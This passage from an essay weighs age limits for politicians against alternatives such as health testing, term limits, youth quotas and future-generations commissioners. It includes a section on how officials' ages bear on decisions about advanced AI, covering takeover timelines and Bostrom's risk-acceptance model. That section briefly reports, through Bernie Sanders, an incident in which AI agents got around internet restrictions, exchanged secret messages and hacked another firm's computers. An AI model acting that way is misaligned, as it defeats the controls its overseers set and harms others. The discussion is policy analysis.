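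| Gonzales: not 70 when sworn in | 69 | 69 | 69 |

James's limit of 75 is slightly stricter for senators than Gonzales's limit of 70, because a Senate term lasts six years, but it is looser for presidents. Donald Trump was 70 when he first took office and 74 when he left, so James's rule would have allowed him to run in 2016 but not in 2020 or 2024. Gonzales's rule would have kept him out all three times. People debating whether the limit should be 70 or 75 can easily miss that changing the date on which it applies can matter more than a difference of five years.

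In the first half of 2026 Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago who was considering a run for president, called for an age limit of 75 in all three branches of government. *How old is too old?*, an article from the news site SAN, reports that he wanted it to cover cabinet members and federal judges as well as elected officials. He was 66, so under his proposed limit he could serve one presidential term after the 2028 election but not two. Emanuel argued that the armed forces and large companies already make people leave by 75. Gonzales's figures support his point about companies, since only 1% of firms in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, have a chief executive aged 78 or over.

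*America* also called for an amendment setting the age limit at 75 in its September 2026 issue, but conceded that this could take decades. The Brennan Center's *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026) suggests a limit of 80. Like Gonzales, it argues that the framers did not need a maximum age because average life expectancy was then only about 40.

That figure is misleading because it includes the many people who died as children. Those who reached middle age often lived much longer. Gonzales himself notes that the first six presidents served into their mid-to-late sixties and that Benjamin Franklin signed the Constitution at 81. The framers knew that politicians could grow old in office, but they may not have imagined that two dozen members of Congress would be at or near 81.

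The November 2026 elections did not bring an amendment closer to passing. Dent and Merica (2026) explain in *Congress is getting older, and Americans aren't happy* that a proposed amendment expires if it hasn't passed by the end of a Congress. The present Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to start again in the next one.

Even term limits, which members of Congress like better than age limits, are far from having enough declared support in Congress to pass as an amendment. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Ralph Norman have introduced a term limits amendment in five Congresses in a row. The latest version had 115 co-sponsors in the House and 19 in the Senate. Counting Cruz and Norman, that is 40% of the votes needed in the House and 30% in the Senate.

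An age limit could be easier to pass if it exempted sitting members, as Gonzales suggests, though he admits the country would then wait a long time for results. Newcomers might also be more willing to vote for one, because a 50-year-old elected in 2026 could serve for 25 years before reaching a limit of 75 and would get a chance at a committee chair sooner.

### How many members a limit would remove

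An age limit of 80 would remove 24 of the 535 members of Congress, according to counts published earlier in 2026. SAN counts 17 senators and 45 representatives over 75, so a limit at about that age would remove 62 members. America reports that a third of the Senate is over 70, which is about 33 senators, or roughly twice the number over 75. If the same ratio holds in the House, about 87 representatives are over 70, and a limit of 70 would remove about 120 members in all.

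The last column of the table estimates how much the average age of Congress, now 58.9, would fall under each limit. The estimates assume that the departing members average 83, 79 and 76 under the three limits, and that their replacements average 51, close to the figure for recent newcomers.

| Limit | Members removed | Share of Congress | Average age afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 4% | about 57½ |
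| 75 | 62 | 12% | about 55½ |
| 70 | about 120 | about 22% | about 53½ |

Even the strictest of these limits would leave members of Congress about five years older, on average, than members of the British House of Commons. Nearly half of the members that a limit of 80 would exclude weren't running again in 2026 anyway.

A lower limit would do more to prevent deaths in office. Five members of the present Congress had died by late April 2026, at the ages of 65, 70, 75, 77 and 80, according to Craig. If members had to leave on reaching the limit, a limit of 80 would have removed one of the five before they died, a limit of 75 three and a limit of 70 four. But the limit of 70 would have removed about 120 members in total, nearly all of whom were still alive.

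These numbers also depend on whether a limit removes sitting members or only bars candidates. Jim Risch, the Idaho senator who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, sought another term in 2026 at 83 and would be 89 at the end of it. If Chuck Grassley served a ninth term, he would be 101 by the end.

### What voters tell pollsters

Change Research, a polling firm that works for campaigns and advocacy groups, surveyed 2,006 registered voters in July 2026. It found that 83% supported a maximum age for Congress, with a margin of error of 2.3 points (*Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials*, 2026). Support was almost as high for limits on governors, presidents and Supreme Court justices. In May, a Marist poll for NPR and PBS News had found that about eight in ten Americans favoured a limit for Congress, according to Dent and Merica.

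| Poll | Whom the limit would cover | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2022 | Elected officials | 58% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Congress | 81% |
| Pew, July 2023 | Elected officials in Washington | 79% |
| Pew, July 2023 | Supreme Court justices | 74% |
| Marist, May 2026 | Congress | about 80% |
| Change Research, July 2026 | Congress | 83% |
| Change Research, July 2026 | President | 79% |
| Change Research, July 2026 | Supreme Court justices | 78% |

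YouGov asked different questions in its two polls, so the 23-point rise in a year may not reflect a large change of opinion. The first question was about elected officials in general, which could include a popular local mayor, and the second was only about Congress. Support has hardly changed since 2023, even though the pollsters used different wording and Change Research surveyed only registered voters.

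Republicans' and Democrats' support for age limits seems to depend partly on who is in power, probably because some people answer with a particular official in mind. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 82% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they wanted an age limit for elected officials in Washington. In 2026, with Donald Trump in office, 89% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans told Change Research that they wanted one for the presidency. Some of the reversal may come from the difference in questions, since the second was about the presidency alone. But in both polls Democrats were much keener than Republicans on a limit for Supreme Court justices, and the Court has had a conservative majority throughout.

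Voters who want an age limit would set it much lower than most reformers propose. In a Change Research poll, 31% of those who wanted a limit preferred 70, 30% preferred 65, 21% preferred 75 and only 12% chose 80 or older. The median age in the Senate was 64.7 when the present Congress opened, so a limit of 65 would remove about half of all senators.

Voters who want an age limit disagree about what it should be. If 83% of voters want a limit and 61% of those want it at 70 or lower, only about half of all voters clearly favour a limit that low. Many who prefer 65 would presumably accept 80 as better than nothing, but some might think it pointless. The evidence on ageing also provides little justification for a limit of 65, since dementia is still rare at that age.

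This support seems to come more from worry about officials' ability than from worry about the distant future. Dent and Merica attribute the results partly to concern about the health and mental sharpness of Biden, Trump and members of Congress. Gonzales told them that many people have a relative of that age whom they love but wouldn't want as president. In the Change Research poll, 86% of voters also wanted officials above a certain age to publish regular health and cognitive evaluations, slightly more than the share who wanted an age limit for Congress.

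Dislike of career politicians probably also contributes to support for age limits. In the same Pew survey, 90% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats supported limiting the number of terms in Congress, according to The Blaze's *Sen Cruz and GOP colleagues reintroduce constitutional amendment*. Term limits were more popular than age limits in both parties.

### Why the same voters re-elect old incumbents

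In 2025, Mitch McConnell dismissed calls for new limits by telling reporters, "We have term limits now. They're called elections." On this view, voters would vote old politicians out if they really objected to them.

In a July 2026 CNN survey reported by the magazine America, 70% of people said they would be uneasy or upset if their party nominated someone over 70. In June 2023, only 3% of adults told Pew that the best age for a president was 70 or more, while 49% preferred someone in their fifties. A year later, the two main parties were preparing to nominate Biden, then 81, and Trump, who had just turned 78.

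But people consider age alone when they answer a poll question about it, and on election day they choose between particular candidates. A Democrat who thinks 82 is too old may still vote for an 82-year-old Democrat over a 50-year-old Republican, because the Republican would vote the other way on abortion, taxes and most other issues.

In a primary, voters can choose a younger candidate without switching parties, but the other obstacles remain. Suppose 60% of a party's primary voters want someone younger than their incumbent, and four younger candidates divide those votes equally. Each gets 15%, and the incumbent wins with 40%. A run-off would prevent this, but many states don't hold one. Strong challengers may also wait for the incumbent to retire, which leaves voters with weaker ones.

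Incumbents also start with more money and a familiar name. David Hogg, then a vice-chair of the Democratic National Committee, promised in 2025 that his group would spend $20 million helping younger challengers in safe Democratic districts. Gonzales expected most such campaigns to fail. He warned that some people would take those defeats as evidence that voters trust elderly politicians, when incumbents' advantages would explain them better.

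Seniority gives voters another reason to keep an old member they might otherwise replace. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Iowa replaced him with a newcomer while every other state kept its veterans, Iowa would lose influence and the Senate would be hardly any younger. A limit that applied to every state would remove that disadvantage. An Iowan can therefore vote for Grassley and support a rule that would force him to retire.

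## Decisions about advanced AI

An official's age makes the most difference to their personal stake in a decision when the effects arrive ten to fifty years later. Nobody knows whether the main effects of advanced AI will arrive in that period. Some researchers expect AI to transform or endanger human life within a few years, when most of today's officials will still be alive. Others expect the largest changes around the middle of the century, when nearly all of today's 80-year-olds will be dead.

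### Three years or twenty-four

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems would make the decisions that humans make today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

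Paul Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If nothing slows development, he sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

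Most forecasters in a larger survey expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they estimated when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought this 80% likely to happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2047. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, which falls between Christiano's date and those in the survey.

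These forecasts concern different events. AI that outperforms most professionals could exist for years without taking over, and a takeover might not require AI that can do every job. Each event would matter enormously, and who lives to see it depends heavily on when it happens. The table shows the chance of being alive at each date, based on the Social Security Administration's life table.

| Date | Man aged 80 now | Woman aged 80 now | Man aged 40 now | Woman aged 40 now |
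|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (Christiano's three years) | 83% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| 2038 (Ord's median) | 26% | 35% | 95% | 97% |
| 2050 (median expert) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 85% | 91% |

The median doesn't show how uncertain the experts are. If their milestone comes this century, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the chances are spread evenly between those dates, and after allowing for the one-in-five chance that the milestone doesn't come this century, an 80-year-old man has about a 12% chance of living to see it and an 80-year-old woman about 15%. A 40-year-old has a better than 50% chance.

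Older officials who live to see a takeover would still have less to lose from it than younger ones. An 80-year-old who dies in a takeover in 2027 loses about nine years of life on average, and a 40-year-old about forty. The danger would also stand out less to the older person. Christiano's 10% estimate for a takeover in the next year is almost twice an 80-year-old man's chance of dying from ordinary causes in that time, but more than thirty times a 40-year-old man's. This comparison is rough, because a takeover might leave many people alive. Still, short timelines shrink the gap between what old and young officials have at stake without removing it.

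If Christiano is right, an upper age limit would probably come too late to affect decisions about AI. No constitutional amendment setting an age limit for Congress is close to passing, and the plan for the House of Lords would not remove anyone before July 2029. If the median expert is right, voters will elect another eleven Congresses before 2050, and today's 80-year-olds will make few of the later decisions whether or not there is a limit.

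Officials who will not live to see advanced AI might still make some of the important early decisions about it. Ord thinks governments should hedge against AI arriving soon while also building institutions and treaties that may need many years. He warns that uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date. An official of any age who would rather not deal with AI can assume it will arrive in 2050, but an 80-year-old who assumes this can also treat it as somebody else's problem.

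### What self-interest would recommend

Advanced AI might give old officials a selfish reason to hurry, because some people hope it will cure the diseases of old age.

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence makes this motive precise. He adopts a person-affecting view, a moral view that counts only effects on people who exist now. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of later generations doesn't count. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

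Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

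Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than the 40 they have left without superintelligence if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In general, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − (years left without superintelligence / years left with it). This threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

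Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, old people should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI than young people. The table applies his formula to three ages, using approximate years left from the life table. The last column separately calculates how long a purely selfish person would want to wait. It assumes that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, that safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life. These three numbers are invented. The ranges cover men and women.

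| Age | Years left | Highest acceptable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Best wait before launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 96.4% | 29% | 22 to 25 years |
| 50 | 32 | 97.7% | 38% | 14 to 17 years |
| 80 | 9 | 99.4% | 69% | 2 to 3 years |

If a successful AI launch brings 1,400 years of life and the only choice is now or never, age hardly matters, because a selfish person of any age would accept almost any risk of death. If success adds only 20 years, a 30-year-old would accept a risk of up to 29% and an 80-year-old up to 69%, so their decisions differ only when the risk is between those limits. Bostrom also considers the case where life becomes twice as good as well as longer, which raises the limits to 64% and 84% and halves the gap between them.

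Age matters most when waiting is possible. Each year of delay makes launching advanced AI safer, but a man of 80 has a 5.6% chance of dying during the first year, compared with 0.2% for a man of 30. In this example, the 80-year-old would launch while the risk is still around 40%, and the 30-year-old would wait until it is below 5%. Bostrom's own formula, which assumes a constant yearly risk of death, gives the average person a wait of about nine years with the same numbers.

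A selfish old official would therefore be in a hurry, like Ganesh's old men, but to stay alive rather than to win fame. A selfish newcomer of about 50 who replaced a selfish 80-year-old would prefer to wait more than ten years longer.

However, the old gain most from hurrying only if the benefits come quickly. Bostrom points out, when discussing AI slightly less advanced than superintelligence, that many new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach large numbers of people. Suppose the 20 extra years go only to people who are still alive ten years after the launch. Fewer than half of today's 80-year-olds would live that long, so the highest risk they should accept falls from 69% to just under half. If the treatments took twenty years, only about 3% would live to receive them, and an 80-year-old should accept a risk of only about 6%. The 30-year-old's threshold stays at 28%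 in both cases. With a twenty-year delay, a selfish old official would therefore be much more cautious than a selfish young one.

### Grandchildren, future people and consent

Few officials care only about themselves. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would like to live longer but also has grandchildren. Suppose an 80-year-old values the years of one 30-year-old grandchild as much as their own. Together they have 59 years left, or 99 if superintelligence adds 20 years to each life. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 59/99, or 40%, compared with 69% if the 80-year-old counted only their own years.

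Bostrom expects such feelings to be "roughly a wash" overall, because young people also love parents and grandparents who can't wait long. That may be true of a whole population, but old officials are different. An 80-year-old senator's parents are almost certainly dead, so concern for close family mostly favours waiting. A 45-year-old senator with a small child and an ailing father may be pulled both ways.

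Bostrom also describes how excluding the old could lead to endless delay. If the people who decide on a launch are never very old or very sick, waiting a few decades may always suit them. By then, a new group of the same age will have replaced them and will also prefer to wait. He thinks competition between AI developers would probably prevent this, but is more concerned about it if a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. An upper age limit for such a body would make endless delay more likely. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on whether one wants superintelligence at all.

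In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to how Bostrom sets up the question. Bostrom's model leaves out people who don't exist yet, and so also leaves out the concern that many living people have for future generations. Häggström also thinks the model should count what people want rather than years of good life. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

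Häggström gives his age as 58, and an American man of that age can expect to live about 23 more years. If success would give him 1,400 years of life, Bostrom's formula implies that he should accept a risk of up to 98%. Yet he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom allows for this by noting that people may care about others, hold different beliefs about the risk or misjudge their own interests. But the more such exceptions there are, the less the formula can predict about how an 80-year-old official would act.

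Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a step without the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning this. This requirement would bind officials of every age. It would also make their personal stake less important, since an 80-year-old who wanted to hurry would first have to persuade billions of people with longer to live.

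Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. He fears that policymakers will treat the paper's calculations as advice, and the thought of them reading it gives him nightmares. A 45-year-old official who sincerely wanted the best for everyone now alive could follow the same reasoning, so the danger Häggström sees isn't limited to old or selfish officials.

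### What older Americans want

Older Americans are the least keen to speed up AI, though they should be the keenest if a wish for longer life governed people's views of it. In a May 2026 poll, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, as did 64% of adults under 30 (YouGov, 2026). The share was 79% among those aged 65 and over, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, which appears to describe the same poll. In another poll a few weeks later, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of those aged 45 and over (YouGov, 2026).

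Young adults tend to be more pessimistic about AI than older adults. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The share among young adults rose by 11 percentage points in a year, the largest increase of any age group. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), younger adults were more pessimistic about the next twenty years, while older adults were more often unsure.

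These polls are evidence against the idea that old people are generally impatient for advanced AI, but they barely test Bostrom's reasoning. Someone who associates AI with chatbots and lost jobs has no selfish reason to hurry. A better test would be to tell people of different ages that a system might cure ageing and might kill everyone, then ask what odds they would accept. Officials may also hear more than the public does about the possible medical benefits of advanced AI, especially from companies that want to build it.

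### Lawmakers who don't use AI

Critics also worry that older lawmakers know too little about AI to regulate it. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they never or rarely used AI. "Heavens no," said Roger Wicker, the 75-year-old chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jim Risch, the 83-year-old chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, doesn't personally use it either. Maxine Waters, 88, couldn't remember whether she had ever used it.

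The article doesn't show that old lawmakers use AI less than young ones, because it only lists non-users by name and doesn't give the share of lawmakers at each age who don't use AI. Congress is old, and its committee leaders are older still, so a list of prominent non-users would include many people in their seventies and eighties even if age made no difference to AI use.

Individual officials' use of AI doesn't closely follow their age either. Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, is 48 and says he uses AI only when a search engine summarises results for him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is 54 and said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it. John Hickenlooper, a 74-year-old senator, uses it "for everything" and could hardly believe that any of his colleagues didn't. Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to school for a master's degree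 in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. An age limit of 75 would remove both of them but not Johnson.

Familiarity with AI may well differ by age, as it often does with new technology. If so, the difference is probably mostly a cohort effect, since people now in their forties have used computers for most of their lives. At 80 they would still be familiar with chatbots, but they might be as unfamiliar with the newest technology as 80-year-olds may be today.

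It is also unclear how much using AI helps someone regulate it. Frank Pallone, 74, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he didn't think he had ever used it. He later told Otterbein and colleagues in a statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. Tim Kaine, a 68-year-old senator, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than the technology's.

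Pallone has a point, since legislators pass laws on aircraft and surgery without being pilots or surgeons. But the effects of heroin have been well known for a century, while AI changes within months. A senator who tried AI two years ago, or never, may underestimate what it can do now. Rob Flaherty, a 35-year-old Democratic strategist, argues that lawmakers have to understand what AI can do before they can decide what to do about it.

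Using AI daily would teach a senator more about some questions than others. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise documents will soon learn how good it is at office work and how often it makes mistakes, which is useful for thinking about jobs or schools. The same person will learn almost nothing about whether thousands of AI agents could escape human control, because a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show how such agents would behave. Lawmakers depend on experts and safety tests for that. Rosa DeLauro, who is 83 and the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, doesn't use AI but told the reporters that she needed a primer on it. A briefing would teach her more about such dangers than a month of everyday chatbot use.

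### An 85-year-old who wants to stop

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is 85, and an American man of that age can expect to live about six more years. By Bostrom's formula, a selfish person in his position should accept a 77% risk of catastrophe for a chance of 20 more years. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (September 2026), Sanders instead called for an immediate pause in advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

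His reasons concern the control of AI, not his own lifespan. He describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged secret messages and hacked into another company's computers. He also quotes leaders of AI companies who admit that their systems are hard to control. He argues that if these companies are losing control of their systems, society shouldn't let them build more powerful ones, and that the public should decide the matter rather than a few rich companies.

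Three weeks later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, published a bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval before releasing such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

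A permanent ban would rule out the medical benefits Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring, so Sanders is proposing to give up something people his age might want more than anyone. Like McConnell's work on the courts, his bill shows that an old politician can care about a future he won't see. But Sanders might also expect the danger within his own lifetime, in which case the bill would protect him too. He has criticised large companies for decades, so he might well have taken the same position at 50.

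Donald Trump, who is 80, takes nearly the opposite view. He opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Younger politicians share that worry. Both men have fewer than ten years left on average, so their politics explain the disagreement much better than their ages do.

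Sanders and Casar want the same ban, although Casar, who is in his thirties, has decades longer to live with the results of their bill. Mandatory retirement at 80 would have removed Sanders from the Senate in 2021, and Casar would have needed another senator to introduce the bill.

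## Alternatives to an age limit

An age limit that removed Bernie Sanders would also remove a colleague of the same age who could no longer follow a debate, without distinguishing between them. Governments that want to be more selective could test officials' health, limit how long anyone holds power, or give more influence to people who will live with the results of decisions. Most of these measures address only one of the complaints about old officials, but several would also improve the decisions of younger ones.

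### Health disclosure and cognitive tests

A disclosure rule would make officials publish regular reports on their health and leave voters to decide how to respond. Most voters like the idea, at least for officials above a certain age. A rule that applied at every age would cover a congressman in his fifties who misses months of work as well as an 84-year-old in hospital. The main danger is that officials would avoid treatment they had to report, especially for depression. A narrower rule might cover only conditions that keep someone from working for more than a month.

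Cognitive tests raise the problem of who should give them. An official's own doctor has a duty to the patient, and a doctor employed by Congress would be judging the people who fund the post. Independent examiners would be better, as long as politicians don't pick them. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill suggest letting professional associations choose the staff of government research institutes, to keep that choice away from politicians. Medical associations could choose examiners in the same way.

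Even an accurate dementia test would wrongly flag many healthy people. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have dementia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each age group, using the dementia rates that Manly and colleagues found among Americans.

| Age | Have dementia | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who have dementia |
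|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 97 | 22% |
| 75–79 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 91 | 47% |
| 80–84 | 180 | 162 | 18 | 82 | 66% |

Dementia is probably less common among officials than among other people their age, which makes a positive result less reliable. If the true rate among the 24 members of Congress aged 80 or older were 10%, the test would flag about two members with dementia and two without it. If each year's errors were independent, a healthy senator who took the test every year of a six-year term would have a 47% chance of failing at least once.

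Requiring people to fail a second test would cut the number wrongly flagged among the 1,000 people aged 80 to 84 from 82 to about 8, but raise the number missed from 18 to 34. In practice, the number wrongly flagged would fall less, since someone who fails the first test because of poor hearing may well fail the second too. A bad score therefore justifies a full medical examination but is weak grounds for removing someone from office.

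A good score can also hide a long decline in someone who started out very able. Comparing officials with their own earlier scores would catch more of this decline, but only if they took the test when they first entered office.

Change Research points out that Congress can remove an incapacitated member only by voting to expel them. In its July 2026 poll, 87% of voters wanted a formal removal process, with support higher among those aged 65 and over (91%) than among those under 35 (82%). Such a process would need protection against abuse, because a party with a majority as narrow as the one that passed Trump's tax bill in the House would be tempted to find an opponent unfit.

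### Limits on terms and committee chairs

Term limits address entrenchment, the hold on power that comes from decades in the same office. Under a twelve-year limit, a senator elected at 30 would have to leave at 42, while one elected at 70 could stay until 82. Such a limit would open many more seats than an age limit of 80, but mostly by removing people in their fifties and sixties.

The effect of term limits on long-run decisions is hard to predict. If every senator served two terms and then had to leave, half of all terms would be last terms, which could free senators to accept short-term pain. But a senator forced out at 42 needs another job, perhaps with a company affected by the laws they are voting on, so they might try to please future employers instead of voters. A senator who retires at 80 usually doesn't need another job.

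Opponents also worry that influence would pass from inexperienced legislators to governors, officials and lobbyists. A legislator with four years' experience may have to rely on a lobbyist with twenty to explain how a tax works. Length of service made no difference to judges' citations in Ash and MacLeod's study, but judges, unlike legislators, don't have to negotiate a budget with a governor who knows more about it than they do.

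Term limits for committee chairs are easier to adopt than an age limit, because a party can impose them on its own members without a constitutional amendment. Semafor notes that House Republicans have such limits and House Democrats don't. This may help explain why the top Democrat on the Financial Services Committee was 19 years older than its Republican chair, although one committee is little evidence. A chair who steps down can stay in Congress and keep advising colleagues. Members also have less reason to stay in Congress into their eighties if they can't remain chair.

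Daniella Ballou-Aares, who founded the Leadership Now Project, supports committee limits but thinks establishing a norm of retiring at 75 matters more. A norm needs no amendment, but a powerful member can ignore it. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told Semafor that neither term limits nor age limits are necessary. He cites his own successful bid for the post and those of two colleagues as evidence that Democrats already make difficult choices about who should lead.

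### More seats and votes for the young

A youth quota reserves a share of candidacies or seats for people below a set age. If a tenth of US House seats were reserved for young members whose average age was 30, the average age of the House would fall from 57.9 to about 55, about twice the fall that an age limit of 80 would bring for Congress as a whole. Quotas suit countries where parties run lists of candidates. In the United States, where each district elects one member, a quota would have to bar older candidates from some districts.

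Bidadanure, whose theory of equality between people of different ages came up earlier, gives two arguments for youth quotas. Young members may push for policies that serve the young and for longer-term policies, for example on the environment. Their presence also shows young citizens that they are political equals. Neither argument depends on young people being naturally unselfish or far-sighted.

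In *Can Youth Quotas help avoid Future Disasters?*, Wallimann-Helmer doubts that youth quotas would produce better long-run policy, since people of all ages tend to prefer immediate gains. He still supports including the young, because decisions with long-term effects are more legitimate if the people who will live with those effects help make them. In research on mayors and councils, younger politicians often spent more on child care, which many young families want now, but the evidence that they protect the distant future is much weaker.

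Age-weighted voting would shift power among voters instead of officials. MacAskill has suggested investigating a system that gives people aged 18 to 27 six times the voting weight of people aged 68 and over, with the weight falling in five steps from the youngest group to the oldest. In the United States, this would lower the age of the median voter from 55 to 40. It would also raise the lifetime voting power of someone who dies at 38 from a third to just over half that of someone who lives to 78.

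Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, argues that giving young people's votes more weight would be fair even if it didn't improve policy. If friends are choosing a film and one of them gets nightmares from romantic comedies, that friend should have more say. Similarly, someone who dies a year after an election lives under the new parliament's laws for one year instead of four, and so has less at stake. Angell thinks the young have more at stake than even healthy older voters, because each parliament limits what later ones can easily change.

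The effect of age-weighted voting on long-term policy depends on how differently young and old people vote. John reviews the evidence in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* and finds no stable link between age and support for long-term policies. Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 Swiss referendums and found that a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote in favour of the environment. If that tendency changes steadily with age, making the typical voter 15 years younger would raise support by only about 2.5%, which could change the result of a referendum only if it was close.

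John also describes an experiment by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews that comes close to the decisions officials face. They asked 1,213 Americans about a plan to raise taxes and cut benefits for either 5 or 40 years to avoid much larger increases and cuts afterwards. Age made no discernible difference to the answers. People who opposed the plan mostly doubted that it would work or that later politicians would keep the promise. If such doubts are the main obstacle, making long-term promises harder to break may do more good than making the electorate younger.

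### Pensions that depend on later results

A government could give officials a stake in the future by paying them according to how their decisions turn out. John and MacAskill imagine a second legislative chamber devoted to future generations, with members drawn at random from the public and from various fields of expertise. Decades after the members left, an assessment of the chamber's long-term effects would determine their pensions.

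John proposes a more modest version, an advisory assembly of randomly chosen people under 40. Thirty years later, a second assembly would decide how large a bonus the first had earned, and thirty years after that, a third would decide the second's bonus. Today's members would therefore have to consider what people sixty years from now will think, because the assembly that judges them will be trying to satisfy those people.

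The bonus would give older members little incentive, because few of them would live to collect it. Suppose it is $100,000, payable in thirty years only if the member is still alive. At a discount rate of 4%, it is worth about $25,000 today to a 40-year-old and about $300 at most to a 75-year-old. John and MacAskill therefore suggest an age limit for their chamber. The chamber wouldn't need one if the government paid the bonus to members' heirs, because a 75-year-old with grandchildren would then have a reason to care about the result.

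Judging the results fairly would be much harder. Someone who recommends an expensive flood barrier in 2026 may look foolish in 2056 if no flood has come, even if the barrier was a sensible precaution. The chain of assemblies, if each is paid for pleasing the next, may also pass on a fashionable mistake as easily as good judgement. John and MacAskill call their chamber speculative and say it would need a stronger culture of long-term thinking than any modern country has.

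Some advocates of long-term planning think governments could adopt other reforms straight away. One reform would require governments to publish the expected long-term effects of proposed laws. A bill introduced in the House of Lords would have made British public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. Another reform is to set up research offices inside government. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful. Such offices can't make officials want to plan ahead, but they help officials of any age who already want to and lack good information.

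### Speaking for people not yet born

Several governments have appointed someone to argue for future generations. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. The commissioner can review what a public body is doing and recommend changes, and the body must publish a response that explains why it rejects any recommendation. The commissioner can't block a decision or take a public body to court. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first commissioner used the review power only twice.

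The best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway of about 22 kilometres near Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road conflicted with the 2015 law and that the money would do more good in public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families have no car. The first minister at the time said the law had been instrumental in the decision. Wales later stopped treating new roads as the default answer to transport problems.

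Averchenkova and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this would have happened without a commissioner. Their account relies partly on interviews with people who worked closely with the office and had reason to think well of it. The motorway's expense also gave the government a reason to cancel it. Still, the Welsh case shows that an official with little formal power can affect a large decision when ministers are willing to listen.

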